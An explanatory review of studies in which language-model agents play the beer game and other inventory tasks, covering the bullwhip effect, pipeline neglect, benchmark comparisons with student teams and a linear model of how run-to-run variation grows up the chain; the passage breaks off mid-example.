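# Language-model agents with separate roles in sequential decision tasks: coordination failures, information sharing and decision rules in prompts

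## What is the task, and what does each agent see and decide?

A language-model agent is a large language model that receives a description of its situation each round and returns an action. In a sequential decision task with separate roles, several such agents act in one simulated world over many rounds. Each agent has one role, such as retailer or factory, and sees only that role's part of the situation, called its local state. Its choices change what the other agents face some rounds later.

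Much of the interest comes from operations management. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models could run a supply chain with no human placing the orders. They test this with the beer game, a simulated supply chain that management schools have used since the 1960s. The beer game is the best-studied case, but other experiments use games in which agents draw on a shared resource.

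### The formal model

The usual mathematical description is the partially observable Markov game, which some authors call a partially observable stochastic game. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, a benchmark for language models that manage inventory, write it as a tuple (N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, γ):

- N is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states. A state describes the whole system at one moment; in a supply chain it covers the stock and unfilled orders of every firm and everything in transit between them.
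- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, for instance any whole number of cases to order.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- P is the transition function. It takes the current state and the actions of all the agents, and gives the probability of each possible next state.
- Rᵢ is the reward function of agent i. In an inventory task the reward is usually a cost with a minus sign.
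- γ is a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

A single observation rarely reveals the state, so an agent does better if it can also use what it saw and did before. Zhao and colleagues therefore give each model a memory of its recent observations and actions.

Each agent has its own reward function, so the agents' interests can differ. If they all receive the same reward, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a team problem in which it makes sense to look for the best joint plan.

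The problem is hard even when the agents share a reward, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains. A lone agent can condense everything it has seen into a set of probabilities over the hidden state, and needs nothing more to act well. With two agents, each must also estimate what the other has seen, because the other will act on it.

Garrido-Merchán's smallest example has two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer sees only their own hint, which is right 80% of the time. The pair scores 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If splitting up loses 2 points, both should follow their hints, for an expected score of 5.36. If splitting up loses 20, following the hints yields −0.4 on average, and the best plan is to ignore them and both enter a prearranged door, which yields 0. The hints are equally accurate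 in both cases, so whether the rescuers should use them depends on the penalty for splitting up.

### The rules of the beer game

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, working paper 1987, journal version 1989) gives the classic account of the task. Four players form a chain: retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews the beer and has unlimited capacity. "Upstream" means towards the factory. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order from the next stage upstream, except the factory, which decides how many to brew.

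Paine (2021), in *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction*, lists the steps in each week. Each player takes in the goods that have arrived, ships what the customer has ordered as far as stock allows, and records the stock or the shortfall. The order slips then move one step up the chain, and each player writes a new order. Orders that a player cannot fill form a backlog, which the player must clear before serving new demand.

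Orders and goods both take time to travel. In the version that Long and colleagues describe to their models, an order reaches the supplier after one week, and the goods arrive two weeks after the supplier ships them. The lead time is therefore three weeks if the supplier has the beer in stock, and longer if it does not. Goods ordered but not yet received are called pipeline inventory.

A case in stock costs $0.50 per week and a case of backlog costs $1.00. The system cost is the sum of these costs over all four stages. Sterman's teams competed for the lowest system cost and were not allowed to talk. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, while each of the other three stages sees the orders from the stage below it, a week or more late.

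The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each player's stock and four at every step of the pipeline. The only disturbance comes in week 5, when customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight and stays there.

Experimenters have changed these rules in ways that make raw costs hard to compare across studies. Croson and Donohue, in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, drew weekly demand at random from 0 to 8 and told every player so. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, used the same demand distribution with language models but made each agent responsible for its own cost, whereas Croson and Donohue paid people according to the team's cost. In *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the model plays only the retailer for 25 rounds, and fixed equations run the other three stages. That version tests how well one agent copes with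 delay and provides little evidence about how several agents coordinate.

### How the game becomes a prompt

Long and colleagues turn each stage's local state into a page of text. In their example for the retailer, they tell the model its role, that customers order from it and that it restocks from the wholesaler. They then state the two costs, the two delays and the figures for the week: current inventory, current backlog, the order that just came in, the last order the retailer placed and the last delivery it received. The model must reply with one number, the quantity to order, in a fixed format that a program can read.

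The template has optional slots for further facts, including the pipeline inventory and a budget. With those slots empty, the retailer sees its latest order but not the one before, although both may still be on their way. Long and colleagues ask the model to minimise "your total supply chain costs", which could mean the retailer's own cost or the cost of the whole chain.

### Three weeks at the retailer

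A simple policy handles this situation well. The player first works out the inventory position:

inventory position = stock on hand + pipeline inventory − backlog

The order-up-to rule is then to order enough to raise the position to a fixed target, and nothing if the position has already reached it. The target should cover the demand expected until the new order arrives, plus any safety stock. With a three-week lead time, expected demand of four cases a week and safety stock of 12 cases, the target is 3 × 4 + 12 = 24 cases.

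Suppose the wholesaler can always deliver. In week 5 four cases arrive and customers take eight, so the retailer's stock falls from 12 to 8. Another eight cases are on the way from the orders of weeks 3 and 4. The position is 8 + 8 − 0 = 16, and the retailer orders 8. In week 6 four cases arrive and eight leave. Stock falls to 4, but 12 cases are now on the way, so the position is still 16 and the retailer orders 8 again. In week 7 stock falls to 0 with 16 cases on the way, and the retailer again orders 8. From week 8 onwards, eight cases arrive and eight leave each week.

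Backlog enters the calculation when deliveries fall short. If the wholesaler could send only four of the eight cases due in week 8, the retailer would owe its customers four cases, which would cost it $4 that week. The four missing cases would still be on order, so the position would be 0 + 20 − 4 = 16 and the retailer's order would not change.

Now take a retailer who forgets the pipeline. Each week this player orders what customers have just bought, plus enough to bring the shelf back to 12. While demand is four, that gives the same orders as before. After the step the two players part ways:

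| Week | Stock, order-up-to | Pipeline, order-up-to | Order, order-up-to | Stock, forgetful | Pipeline, forgetful | Order, forgetful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 28 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 16 |
| 9 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 36 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

(Stock is what remains after the week's sales; the pipeline is what is on the way before the new order.)

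Customers ask for exactly eight cases of beer every week from week 5 onward. The forgetful retailer sees the same gap on the shelf each week and orders beer to fill it every time. Its stock peaks at 32 cases in weeks 11 and 12. It orders nothing from week 10 to week 13, its stock runs out, and by week 17 it has a backlog of four cases and orders 24. From week 5 to week 12, the forgetful retailer pays $58 and the other retailer pays $6.

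The comparison makes the order-up-to player look slightly better than it should, because an empty shelf keeps costs low only while demand is perfectly steady. A retailer who wants the 12 spare cases back can raise the target to 3 × 8 + 12 = 36. This requires a one-time order of 12 extra cases, whereas the forgetful player orders 32 extra cases between weeks 5 and 8.

Sterman's own illustration is a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, because the first one has not arrived yet.

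### The bullwhip effect

The wholesaler sees none of this reasoning, only an order that climbs from 4 to 20 and then drops to zero. If the wholesaler reacts in the same way, the distributor sees larger swings still. This growth of order variability from one stage to the next is the bullwhip effect. Long and colleagues measure it within a run of the game as a ratio of variances over time:

bullwhip ratio = Var(orders placed by a stage) ÷ Var(orders placed by the stage below it)

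For the retailer, customer demand replaces the orders from below. A ratio above 1 means amplification. Over weeks 4 to 12 in the example, the ratio is 1 for the order-up-to retailer, whose orders copy demand, and about 35 for the forgetful retailer.

Some papers use another scale. Zhao and colleagues report a ratio of standard deviations, so their value of 2 corresponds to a variance ratio of 4. Long and colleagues use "agent bullwhip" for a separate quantity, the differences between repeated runs of the same game.

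### Why people produce it

Sterman analysed eleven teams, 44 players in all. Their costs averaged ten times those of a simple benchmark rule that used no more information than the players had. Factory orders varied 5.5 times as much as retail orders. To find out why, Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player:

order = expected demand + α × (S′ − stock − β × pipeline)

Here stock is net of any backlog, S′ is the player's target, α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the pipeline that the player takes into account. The forgetful retailer above has α = 1 and β = 0. In Sterman's simulations, α = 1 and β = 1 worked best. The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order. Afterwards most of them blamed the customers and sketched large swings in demand that had not occurred.

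Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, showed that a bullwhip can arise even when players make no mistakes. They start with stable demand, unlimited supply, no fixed cost per order and constant prices. Under these conditions, a constant order-up-to target is optimal and orders exactly match demand. Relaxing the conditions one at a time gives four causes of the bullwhip: buyers revise their forecasts after a surge, inflate their orders when they expect rationing, batch their orders, or stock up when the price is low.

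Forecasting is the cause that matters in the beer game, as when the retailer raises the target from 24 to 36. That player has sensible reasons for ordering 20 cases in week 5, but the wholesaler sees demand jump fivefold. Lee and colleagues prove that when each period's demand carries over a fraction ρ of the last period's level, with ρ between 0 and 1, even the best possible orders vary more than sales, and the excess grows with the lead time. With ρ = 0.5, their formula puts the variance of orders at 1.75 times that of sales with no delay and about 2.8 times with a delay of three periods. They accept that people neglect the pipeline, but suggest that reasonable forecasting may also drive the swings in Sterman's games, where nobody knew what demand would do.

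Croson and Donohue tested that suggestion. The beer game already rules out rationing, batching and price changes, and they also removed the need to forecast by announcing a stable distribution of demand. Theory predicts no bullwhip under these conditions, but their 44 players still produced one. The variance of orders rose in 82% of the steps up the chain, with ratios of 1.73, 2.11 and 1.48 from retailer to factory. The ratios in Sterman's data are 1.77, 1.96 and 1.60, so removing the uncertainty about demand seems to have changed very little. On average, players cut their next order by about a quarter of a case for each extra case in stock, but by only 0.03 of a case for each extra case in the pipeline. All 44 players gave the pipeline less weight than the stock.

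This shows that players neglect the pipeline even when forecasting can't explain it, but it doesn't refute Lee and colleagues, whose causes may well dominate in real markets. Long and colleagues point to another cause from the later literature, uncertainty about what the other players will do. A retailer who knows the order-up-to rule still can't be sure that the wholesaler follows it, and may order extra as protection.

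## How do language-model agents behave when each sees only its own stage?

Language models also produce a bullwhip effect. In each experiment below that put four of them in a supply chain without shared information, orders varied more upstream than downstream. Results differ on how large the effect is, which models handle it best, and whether models or people run the chain at lower cost.

### Order swings under stable demand

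Jiang and colleagues closely followed Croson and Donohue's experiment with human players and kept its stable random demand of 0 to 8 cases a week. Four agents played each game for 20 weeks. Jiang and colleagues tested two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every line-up of models played 32 games.

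Order variance increased upstream by 82% for DeepSeek-V3, 80% for DeepSeek-R1 and 74% for both GPT models. If these figures are averages per step, they correspond to bullwhip ratios of about 1.7 to 1.8, very close to the average of 1.77 across the three ratios for human players in Croson and Donohue.

The delays in the game don't force this outcome. Jiang and colleagues also ran the chain with a simple rule instead of language models. Each stage estimated demand from a moving average of recent sales, used it to set a target, and ordered the target minus its stock and the goods already on their way. That chain showed no significant bullwhip (p = 0.37).

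The variance of the orders themselves, and the costs, look like this when all four agents use the same model:

| Players | Median order variance | Mean order variance | System cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 39.4 | 751 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 29.4 | 487 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 58.5 | 642 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 31.4 | 567 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 20.5 | 8,434 | not given |
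| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 | 1,148 | not given |

Customer demand has a variance of only 6.7, so even the steadiest team's orders varied far more than demand. The reasoning models cut the median order variance by a third or more, and system cost by 35% in the DeepSeek family and 12% in the GPT family. Their orders were steadier at the retailer, but variance still grew from one stage to the next at about the same rate.

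The human rows come from a 2023 replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment at two universities. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the comparison that language models order much more steadily than people. This is true of the means, but a few players with very large orders raise the human means into the thousands. By the median, DeepSeek-V3 is about as erratic as the Dallas players, and GPT-4.1 is slightly more so. The models' advantage seems to come more from avoiding the human extremes than from ordering more steadily than the typical player.

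The agents also may not have known the demand distribution, although Croson and Donohue designed their experiment so that participants would. The prompts that Jiang and colleagues print give the two costs and the agent's current situation, but not the demand range of 0 to 8. An agent that doesn't know the range has to forecast demand, and Lee and colleagues showed that reasonable forecasting can produce a bullwhip even when no one makes an error.

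### Do the agents neglect the pipeline?

People neglect the goods they have already ordered, and Jiang and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They fitted a regression to the orders:

order = a₀ + a_I × stock + a_R × incoming order + a_S × shipments + a_N × outstanding orders + a_t × week + error

Stock here is negative when the agent has a backlog, and pipeline inventory means outstanding orders. According to Jiang and colleagues, a_N = a_I if an agent accounts for the pipeline properly, and a_N > a_I if it neglects the pipeline.

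The inequality looks the wrong way round, because neglect should mean a smaller weight on the pipeline. Their text adds to the confusion by once calling a_N the coefficient on "net stock". Sterman's ordering rule clears this up. Multiplied out, it reads:

order = expected demand + αS′ − α × stock − αβ × pipeline

The coefficients are a_I = −α for stock and a_N = −αβ for the pipeline. Both are negative because a player with more stock or more on order needs to order less. If the player counts the whole pipeline, β is 1 and the coefficients are equal, as in the order-up-to rule in Long and colleagues' theoretical model, where both are −1. If the player counts only part of the pipeline, −αβ is closer to zero than −α, so a_N > a_I is the correct direction for the test. Croson and Donohue's players fit this pattern, with −0.03 for the pipeline and −0.25 for stock.

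The language models failed it everywhere. In all 24 combinations of line-up, model family and information condition, a_N exceeded a_I with p < 0.001.

It is harder to say how much the agents neglect the pipeline, because Jiang and colleagues report p-values but no coefficients. Their sign test counts the agents for which a_N is the larger coefficient, so an agent that gives the pipeline 90% of its proper weight counts the same as one that ignores it. With 128 agents per combination, about 84 such agents are enough for p < 0.001. Readers therefore can't compare the degree of neglect in these models with that in Sterman's players.

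The prompt may also explain part of the result. In each round, the agent sees only that round's message, which covers demand, stock, backlog and arriving deliveries. The message doesn't obviously include orders that the supplier has received but not yet shipped, and an agent with no record of those orders can't subtract them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which also repeats Croson and Donohue's experiment with language models, avoids this problem by giving each agent access to its own past orders and shipments, so it could work out the pipeline from them.

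A smaller uncertainty is how the shipments variable is defined. In the full paper, Jiang and colleagues define it as goods received from the supplier, but in the conference version, *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), it is goods sent to the customer. The choice could matter because goods that have just arrived have moved from the pipeline into stock, and a regression that omits them may assign their effect to one of the other two variables.

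Jiang and colleagues interpret the result as a human-like bias, but their own comparison gives some reason for caution. The moving-average rule passed the test (p = 0.99) because it subtracts the pipeline by construction. Two sets of small neural networks, which they trained on the game by reinforcement learning without any human text, failed it (p < 0.001 and p = 0.021). Neglecting the pipeline may therefore be an easy mistake for any learner in a game with long delays.

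### One stronger model in a weaker team

Jiang and colleagues simulated a company upgrading the agent at only one stage. They replaced a single ordinary model with a reasoning model, trying each of the four positions in turn.

The effect of upgrading one agent to a reasoning model depended on its position in the chain. Upgrading the retailer made orders modestly steadier in the DeepSeek chain and removed the most extreme swings at the factory in the GPT chain. Upgrading the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered that agent's own cost but made order variance worse than in the team with no reasoning model. Only upgrading all four agents gave a clear improvement.

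Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the information each agent sees. The retailer sees real customer demand, so a more capable model can reason from accurate information. An agent further up the supply chain sees orders that its neighbours have already distorted, and a more capable model may react more strongly to the distortion. This explanation fits the pattern, but they don't report how strongly the upgraded agents reacted to incoming orders, which would test it directly.

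In contrast, *LLM Based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026) reports that adding a more capable model to a group of Llama agents in a simulated supply chain can improve both stability and total performance. The two findings may be compatible, since Jiang and colleagues also saw a gain at the retailer, and a very weak team may have more to gain from one competent member. The safer conclusion is that a better model at one stage can raise or lower the chain's performance, depending partly on the stage.

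### Skill at a single decision does not carry over

In AIM-Bench, Zhao and colleagues tested five models on simple stocking decisions and on the beer game, and found that models that did well on the first tended to do poorly on the second.

Their simple task is the newsvendor problem. A seller orders stock once for a single selling period, and anything unsold becomes worthless. If the profit on each sale is large compared with the loss on each unsold item, the best order lies above average demand. People tend to order too close to the average. Zhao and colleagues measure this with an anchoring factor α, which is unrelated to Sterman's α:

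order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

Suppose average demand is 100 and the best order is 150. A model with α = 0 orders 150, one with α = 0.4 orders 130, and one with α = 1 orders 100. If α is above 1, the model orders less than 100, which is further from the best order than average demand is.

| Model | Anchoring factor in the newsvendor problem | Average cost per period in the beer game |
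|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 30.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 20.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | about 0.7 | 21.28 |
| GPT-4o | about 1 | 15.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.38 | 14.72 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring on the newsvendor problem but had the highest cost in the beer game. DeepSeek-V3 did worst on the newsvendor problem and had the lowest cost in the beer game. The ranking of the five models on one task is the reverse of their ranking on the other, except for GPT-4.1 and Qwen, whose costs are nearly equal. With only five models, this could be chance, and it would be odd if skill at one task harmed performance on the other. But the results give no evidence that a test on one-off decisions can identify a good agent for a supply chain with delays.

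All five models in AIM-Bench produced a bullwhip effect. Zhao and colleagues give two ratios per model. Gemini's were the highest, at 19.22 and 28.61, and Qwen's were 13.78 and 23.07. Squaring Gemini's ratios to put them on the variance scale gives about 370 and 820, compared with less than 2 per step in the experiment of Jiang and colleagues. Ratios this large can arise when downstream orders barely vary, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero, so the ranking of models within AIM-Bench is more informative than the size of the ratios.

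In the beer game, Gemini seems to have swung between too much stock and none. It ran out in 52% of periods while holding, on average, nearly three periods' worth of demand. GPT-4o held about the same amount and never ran out. These figures assume that the turnover and stockout columns in the results should be switched. They seem to have been swapped, since the stockout rate is a share of periods and several entries in its column are well above 1. Zhao and colleagues attribute the bullwhip to models overestimating demand, but overestimation alone would have left Gemini with too much stock all the time.

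### Language models against student teams

Long and colleagues used the classic version of the beer game, which has a single step in customer demand. The same model played all four roles, and each agent received only its own local state. They ran the game 30 times with identical settings and compared the results with those of students who had played it at the Georgia Institute of Technology in teams of four to eight.

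They report that GPT-5 mini, with no help beyond the basic prompt, cut costs by 33% relative to the students. The 20-week results are as follows, with the students' median, calculated from the team results that Long and colleagues list, added to their figures:

| Players | System cost over 20 weeks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| Student teams, mean | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
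| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 |
| Student teams, median | 1,735 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 |

Four of the eleven student teams had costs between 4,733 and 8,785, which together made up 76% of the students' total cost. The other seven teams all had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average. So GPT-5 mini had a lower average cost than the students but did worse than most student teams.

Long and colleagues also excluded a twelfth team, with a cost of 208,920, as an anomaly. Including it would raise the student mean about sixfold, to about 20,350, and GPT-5 mini would appear to cut costs by almost 90%, so the mean is a poor basis for a percentage comparison. The median would rise only from 1,735 to 1,880.

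Comparing a model's mean with a human median is not quite fair either. The models also have bad games, which raise their means, so GPT-5 mini's median is probably lower than its mean. In the 25-week version, its average cost was 3,927 and its worst game cost 8,644. Long and colleagues don't give medians for the models, so a comparison of medians isn't possible yet.

The 25-week games show the same pattern with even fewer people. The average covers six student teams. Long and colleagues give it as 6,739, but the listed results average 6,239. The teams' median is 3,528, again a little below GPT-5 mini's.

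The weaker models' results don't depend on which average is used. GPT-4o mini had higher costs than nine of the eleven student teams, and Llama 3.3 70B had higher costs than all of them. The gains within each model family, which don't involve the students, are also large, at 70% from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini and 82% from Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick.

The small Qwen model beat ten of the eleven teams, which is the study's strongest evidence that language models can run the chain well with only local information. It is unclear which model this was, because Long and colleagues call it Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the table of 20-week results. The percentages in the text match the table's numbers, so both names seem to refer to the same games.

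The name matters because Long and colleagues argue that reasoning ability separates good agents from bad ones. Qwen-3 4B can reason at length before it answers, whereas Qwen2.5 3B Instruct is an older model that wasn't trained to do so. If the table has the right name, the best player in the study was the older model, and the argument loses its best example. The results also list the same cost, 7,093, for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. Two different models are unlikely to average exactly the same cost, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

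Reasoning ability also didn't guarantee that a model could follow the rules. Microsoft's Phi-4 and an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. In Jiang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two strong models and had the lowest system cost of the four. The prompt and the required answer format may contribute as much to such failures as the model does.

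### Models of 2026

Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Two tests from 2026 give some evidence on whether the problem persists, but neither puts a named 2026 model in all four roles.

EnterpriseBench, by Yang and colleagues, includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, each playing only the retailer. Customer demand jumps from 100 to 400 in the second of 25 weeks, and the other three stages follow this formula:

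order = incoming order + (400 − stock) + backlog

This is the forgetful retailer's rule from the earlier example, with a target of 400 instead of 12. The model is therefore downstream of three suppliers that are certain to overreact, and it has no information that they will.

Yang and colleagues tried several ways of using each model. The simplest was to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Others gave the model a memory, had it revise its own answers, or let several copies discuss each order. They tested nine methods on the two older models and seven on the two newer ones. Lower costs are better:

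| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25,400 | 19,400 | 56,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53,600 | 30,900 | 54,700 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46,700 | 29,900 | 46,700 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21,200 | 19,900 | 46,700 |

The newer models have no clear advantage. With the same simple method, DeepSeek-V4-Pro incurred almost twice the cost that DeepSeek-V3 did, although it did better on most of the benchmark's written questions about business and finance. GLM-5.2 did well, but its best score is no better than DeepSeek-V3's. The choice of method matters about as much as the choice of model, and no method is reliably good. Discussion between copies gave the lowest cost of all with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1.

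DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same reported cost, 46,700, under five of the seven methods, and DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2 each had it once. This looks suspicious, because independent decisions over 25 weeks would hardly ever add up to the same total. These runs may have fallen back on the same default orders, perhaps because the program could not read the model's reply. If so, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score does not measure its judgement. The tables also give no spread over repeated games and no score for people or for an order-up-to rule, so it is hard to say whether even 19,400 is good.

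DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 appear in three of these studies, and their ranking varies. DeepSeek-V3 incurred lower costs than GPT-4.1 in AIM-Bench and, with step-by-step reasoning, in EnterpriseBench, but higher costs in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. The differences in demand, prompts and rules between versions of the beer game are evidently large enough to change which model looks better.

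The other 2026 test is a single session run by Happily.ai, which sells software for measuring how information moves between employees. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans* (Happily Labs, 2026) presents it as a test involving Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's flagship model. Opus 4.8 designed and ran the session, but a smaller, unnamed model placed the orders, so the result doesn't show how well Opus 4.8 would play.

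The company compared four teams of agents with two teams of people, some of whom had played before. Demand followed the classic step pattern. With the cost per case set at twice the usual level, the agents' teams had an average total cost of 4,709 after 32 weeks, and the human teams 1,814. The agents' largest weekly order, averaged across teams, rose from 16 cases at the retailer to 59 at the factory, while the people's rose from 9 to 18. The agents had a simple prompt and no memory of their strategy from one week to the next. The company acknowledges that a different prompt or a reasoning model might change the result.

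The gap between agents and people is weak evidence because there were so few teams and their experience was so uneven. The company's other benchmark is more useful. The company calculated that the chain would cost 1,472 if every stage simply passed on the order it received, which is less than any of the six teams achieved.

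## Why do small differences between runs grow up the chain and over time?

A language model samples its answers at random, so two runs of the same game soon differ even when customers buy exactly the same amounts. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week beer game 30 times per model, keeping the prompt and the demand the same:

| Model | Mean system cost | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean | Highest cost |
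|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 26% | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 2,103 | 52% | 8,912 |

With GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick, an unlucky run cost more than twice the average.

Expressing the standard deviation as a percentage of mean cost can mislead when the means are far apart. In the 20-week games, GPT-4o mini had the lowest percentage, 13%, and Llama 4 Maverick the highest, 46%. But GPT-4o mini's mean cost was more than three times as high, so the standard deviations were almost equal, at roughly 920 and 960.

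### Measuring the spread between runs

Costs don't show where in the chain the differences arise, so Long and colleagues also compare orders. Take the distributor's order in week 15. Thirty runs give 30 numbers, and those numbers have a variance. Agent bullwhip is the growth of this variance from one stage to the next, or from one week to the next:

Ψ = variance across runs of a stage's order ÷ variance across runs of the order from the stage below, in the same week

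Φ = variance across runs of a stage's order next week ÷ variance across runs of its order this week

An agent bullwhip ratio above 1 means that differences between runs grow up the chain. The ordinary bullwhip ratio compares weeks within one run, so a chain can have a large ordinary bullwhip and no agent bullwhip. This happens if the retailer's orders alternate between 7 and 9 cases and the wholesaler's between 0 and 16, in the same pattern in every run.

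With Qwen-3 4B in all four roles, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed between runs. The wholesaler's orders differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed the most. The spread at each stage also widened over the weeks. Plots from Long and colleagues clearly show the direction of the effect, but the paper gives no values for Ψ or Φ, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### Demand and decisions as separate sources

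If demand also varies, the variance of an order has two parts:

variance of the order = variance, across demand paths, of the average order on each path + average, across demand paths, of the variance between runs on the same path

Suppose a quiet season and a busy season are equally likely. The factory's order in week 10 averages 8 cases in a quiet season and 20 in a busy one, so the variance between seasons is 36. The variance among runs is 16 within a quiet season and 64 within a busy one, which averages to 40. The total variance is 76, and slightly more than half of it comes from the agents' own decisions.

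Long and colleagues use "demand bullwhip" for the growth up the supply chain of variation caused by demand, and "decision bullwhip" for the same growth in variation caused by the agents' decisions. Their 30 runs share the same sequence of demand, so all the variation between runs comes from the agents' decisions.

Another experiment kept demand at four cases every week. Orders still varied between runs, again more so upstream and in later weeks. Demand in the first experiment was also identical across runs, but it included a jump, so the new finding is that the variation can arise without one.

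Human players' orders also fluctuate when demand is constant. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) told every player that customers would buy four cases a week throughout, and started each chain in balance. Ordering four cases every week would have kept costs at their minimum. Yet factory orders averaged 19 cases, and the standard deviation of orders rose in 79% of the steps up the chain. Some players said afterwards that they knew four was the right order but did not trust their teammates to place it. These figures describe swings within a game rather than differences between runs, so they are only a parallel to the agents' result.

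### A linear model of the growth

To explain the growth upstream, Long and colleagues analyse a chain of agents that all follow an order-up-to rule with random errors. They take the forecasting method from earlier work, including *The Impact of Exponential Smoothing Forecasts on the Bullwhip Effect* (Chen, Ryan and Simchi-Levi, 2000). Each week, every stage computes:

forecast = λ × last incoming order + (1 − λ) × previous forecast

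target = θ × forecast + shock

order = target − inventory position

λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the forecast follows new orders. θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers, which was 3 in the earlier retailer example. The shock is a random error in that week's target. It stands for whatever makes a language model answer differently in two runs when the situation is the same.

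Suppose θ = 3, λ = 0.2, and the retailer's target is 10 cases too high in week 1 only. The retailer orders 10 extra cases that week. In week 2 the target returns to normal, but the inventory position still includes the extra cases, so the retailer orders 10 fewer than usual.

The wholesaler responds to the 10 extra cases in week 2. It replaces them, and it also raises its forecast by 0.2 × 10 = 2 and therefore its target by 3 × 2 = 6. Its order is 16 cases above normal. The same thing happens at each further stage, and the later correction grows too:

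| Change from the normal order | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wholesaler | 0 | +16 | −17.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Distributor | 0 | 0 | +25.6 | −29.4 | +0.9 |
| Factory | 0 | 0 | 0 | +41.0 | −50.2 |

The gain Γ summarises what one stage does to variance. One extra case in a single incoming order changes a stage's own orders by 1.6 cases, then by −0.12, then by −0.096, and so on, with each later change 0.8 times the one before. The squares of these numbers add up to 2.6. So if incoming orders vary independently from week to week, the stage's own orders have 2.6 times their variance. For any θ and λ:

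Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

With the example values, this is 1 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.6.

Long and colleagues prove two lower bounds from this. Counting the retailer as stage 1, the part of the order variance due to demand is at least Γᵏ times the variance of demand at stage k. The part due to decisions is at least

2 × (σₖ² + Γσₖ₋₁² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹σ₁²)

where σⱼ² is the variance of the shocks at stage j. The factor of 2 arises because every shock enters the orders twice, first as the error and a week later as its correction.

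If the shocks have the same variance at all four stages, the lower bound for the factory is 2 × (1 + 2.6 + 6.76 + 17.58), or about 56 times the variance of one shock. The exact value is about 65. The bounds for the retailer, wholesaler and distributor are 2, 7.2 and 20.7. Shocks at the retailer account for 35 of the factory's 56 because three other stages amplify them. A steadier retailer should therefore help most, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that upgrading a single agent made orders steadier only when that agent was the retailer.

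Slow forecasts reduce the amplification but don't stop the shocks from adding up. With λ = 0.05, Γ is only 1.32. By the bounds, demand variance roughly triples by the time it reaches the factory, while the factory's decision part is still about 13 times the variance of one shock. Long and colleagues therefore argue that the agents' own randomness can become the main source of variation in a chain with stable forecasts.

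### Growth over time needs more than the linear model

Long and colleagues also prove that in the linear model the variance between runs never falls from one week to the next, though it can stop rising. In the example, the factory's variance in weeks 1 to 5 is 1, 4.6, 14.1, 39.5 and 64.7 times the variance of one shock, and it barely changes after that. If the spread between real runs keeps widening for longer, something outside the linear model must be causing it.

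A likely candidate is the order-up-to rule, which the linear model gives to every agent. An agent following that rule counts the whole pipeline, but Jiang and colleagues found that language models don't. The forgetful retailer from the first example shows the difference this makes. Suppose customers buy four cases every week, the wholesaler always delivers, and the retailer has 12 cases in stock. In week 5 the retailer orders five cases by mistake.

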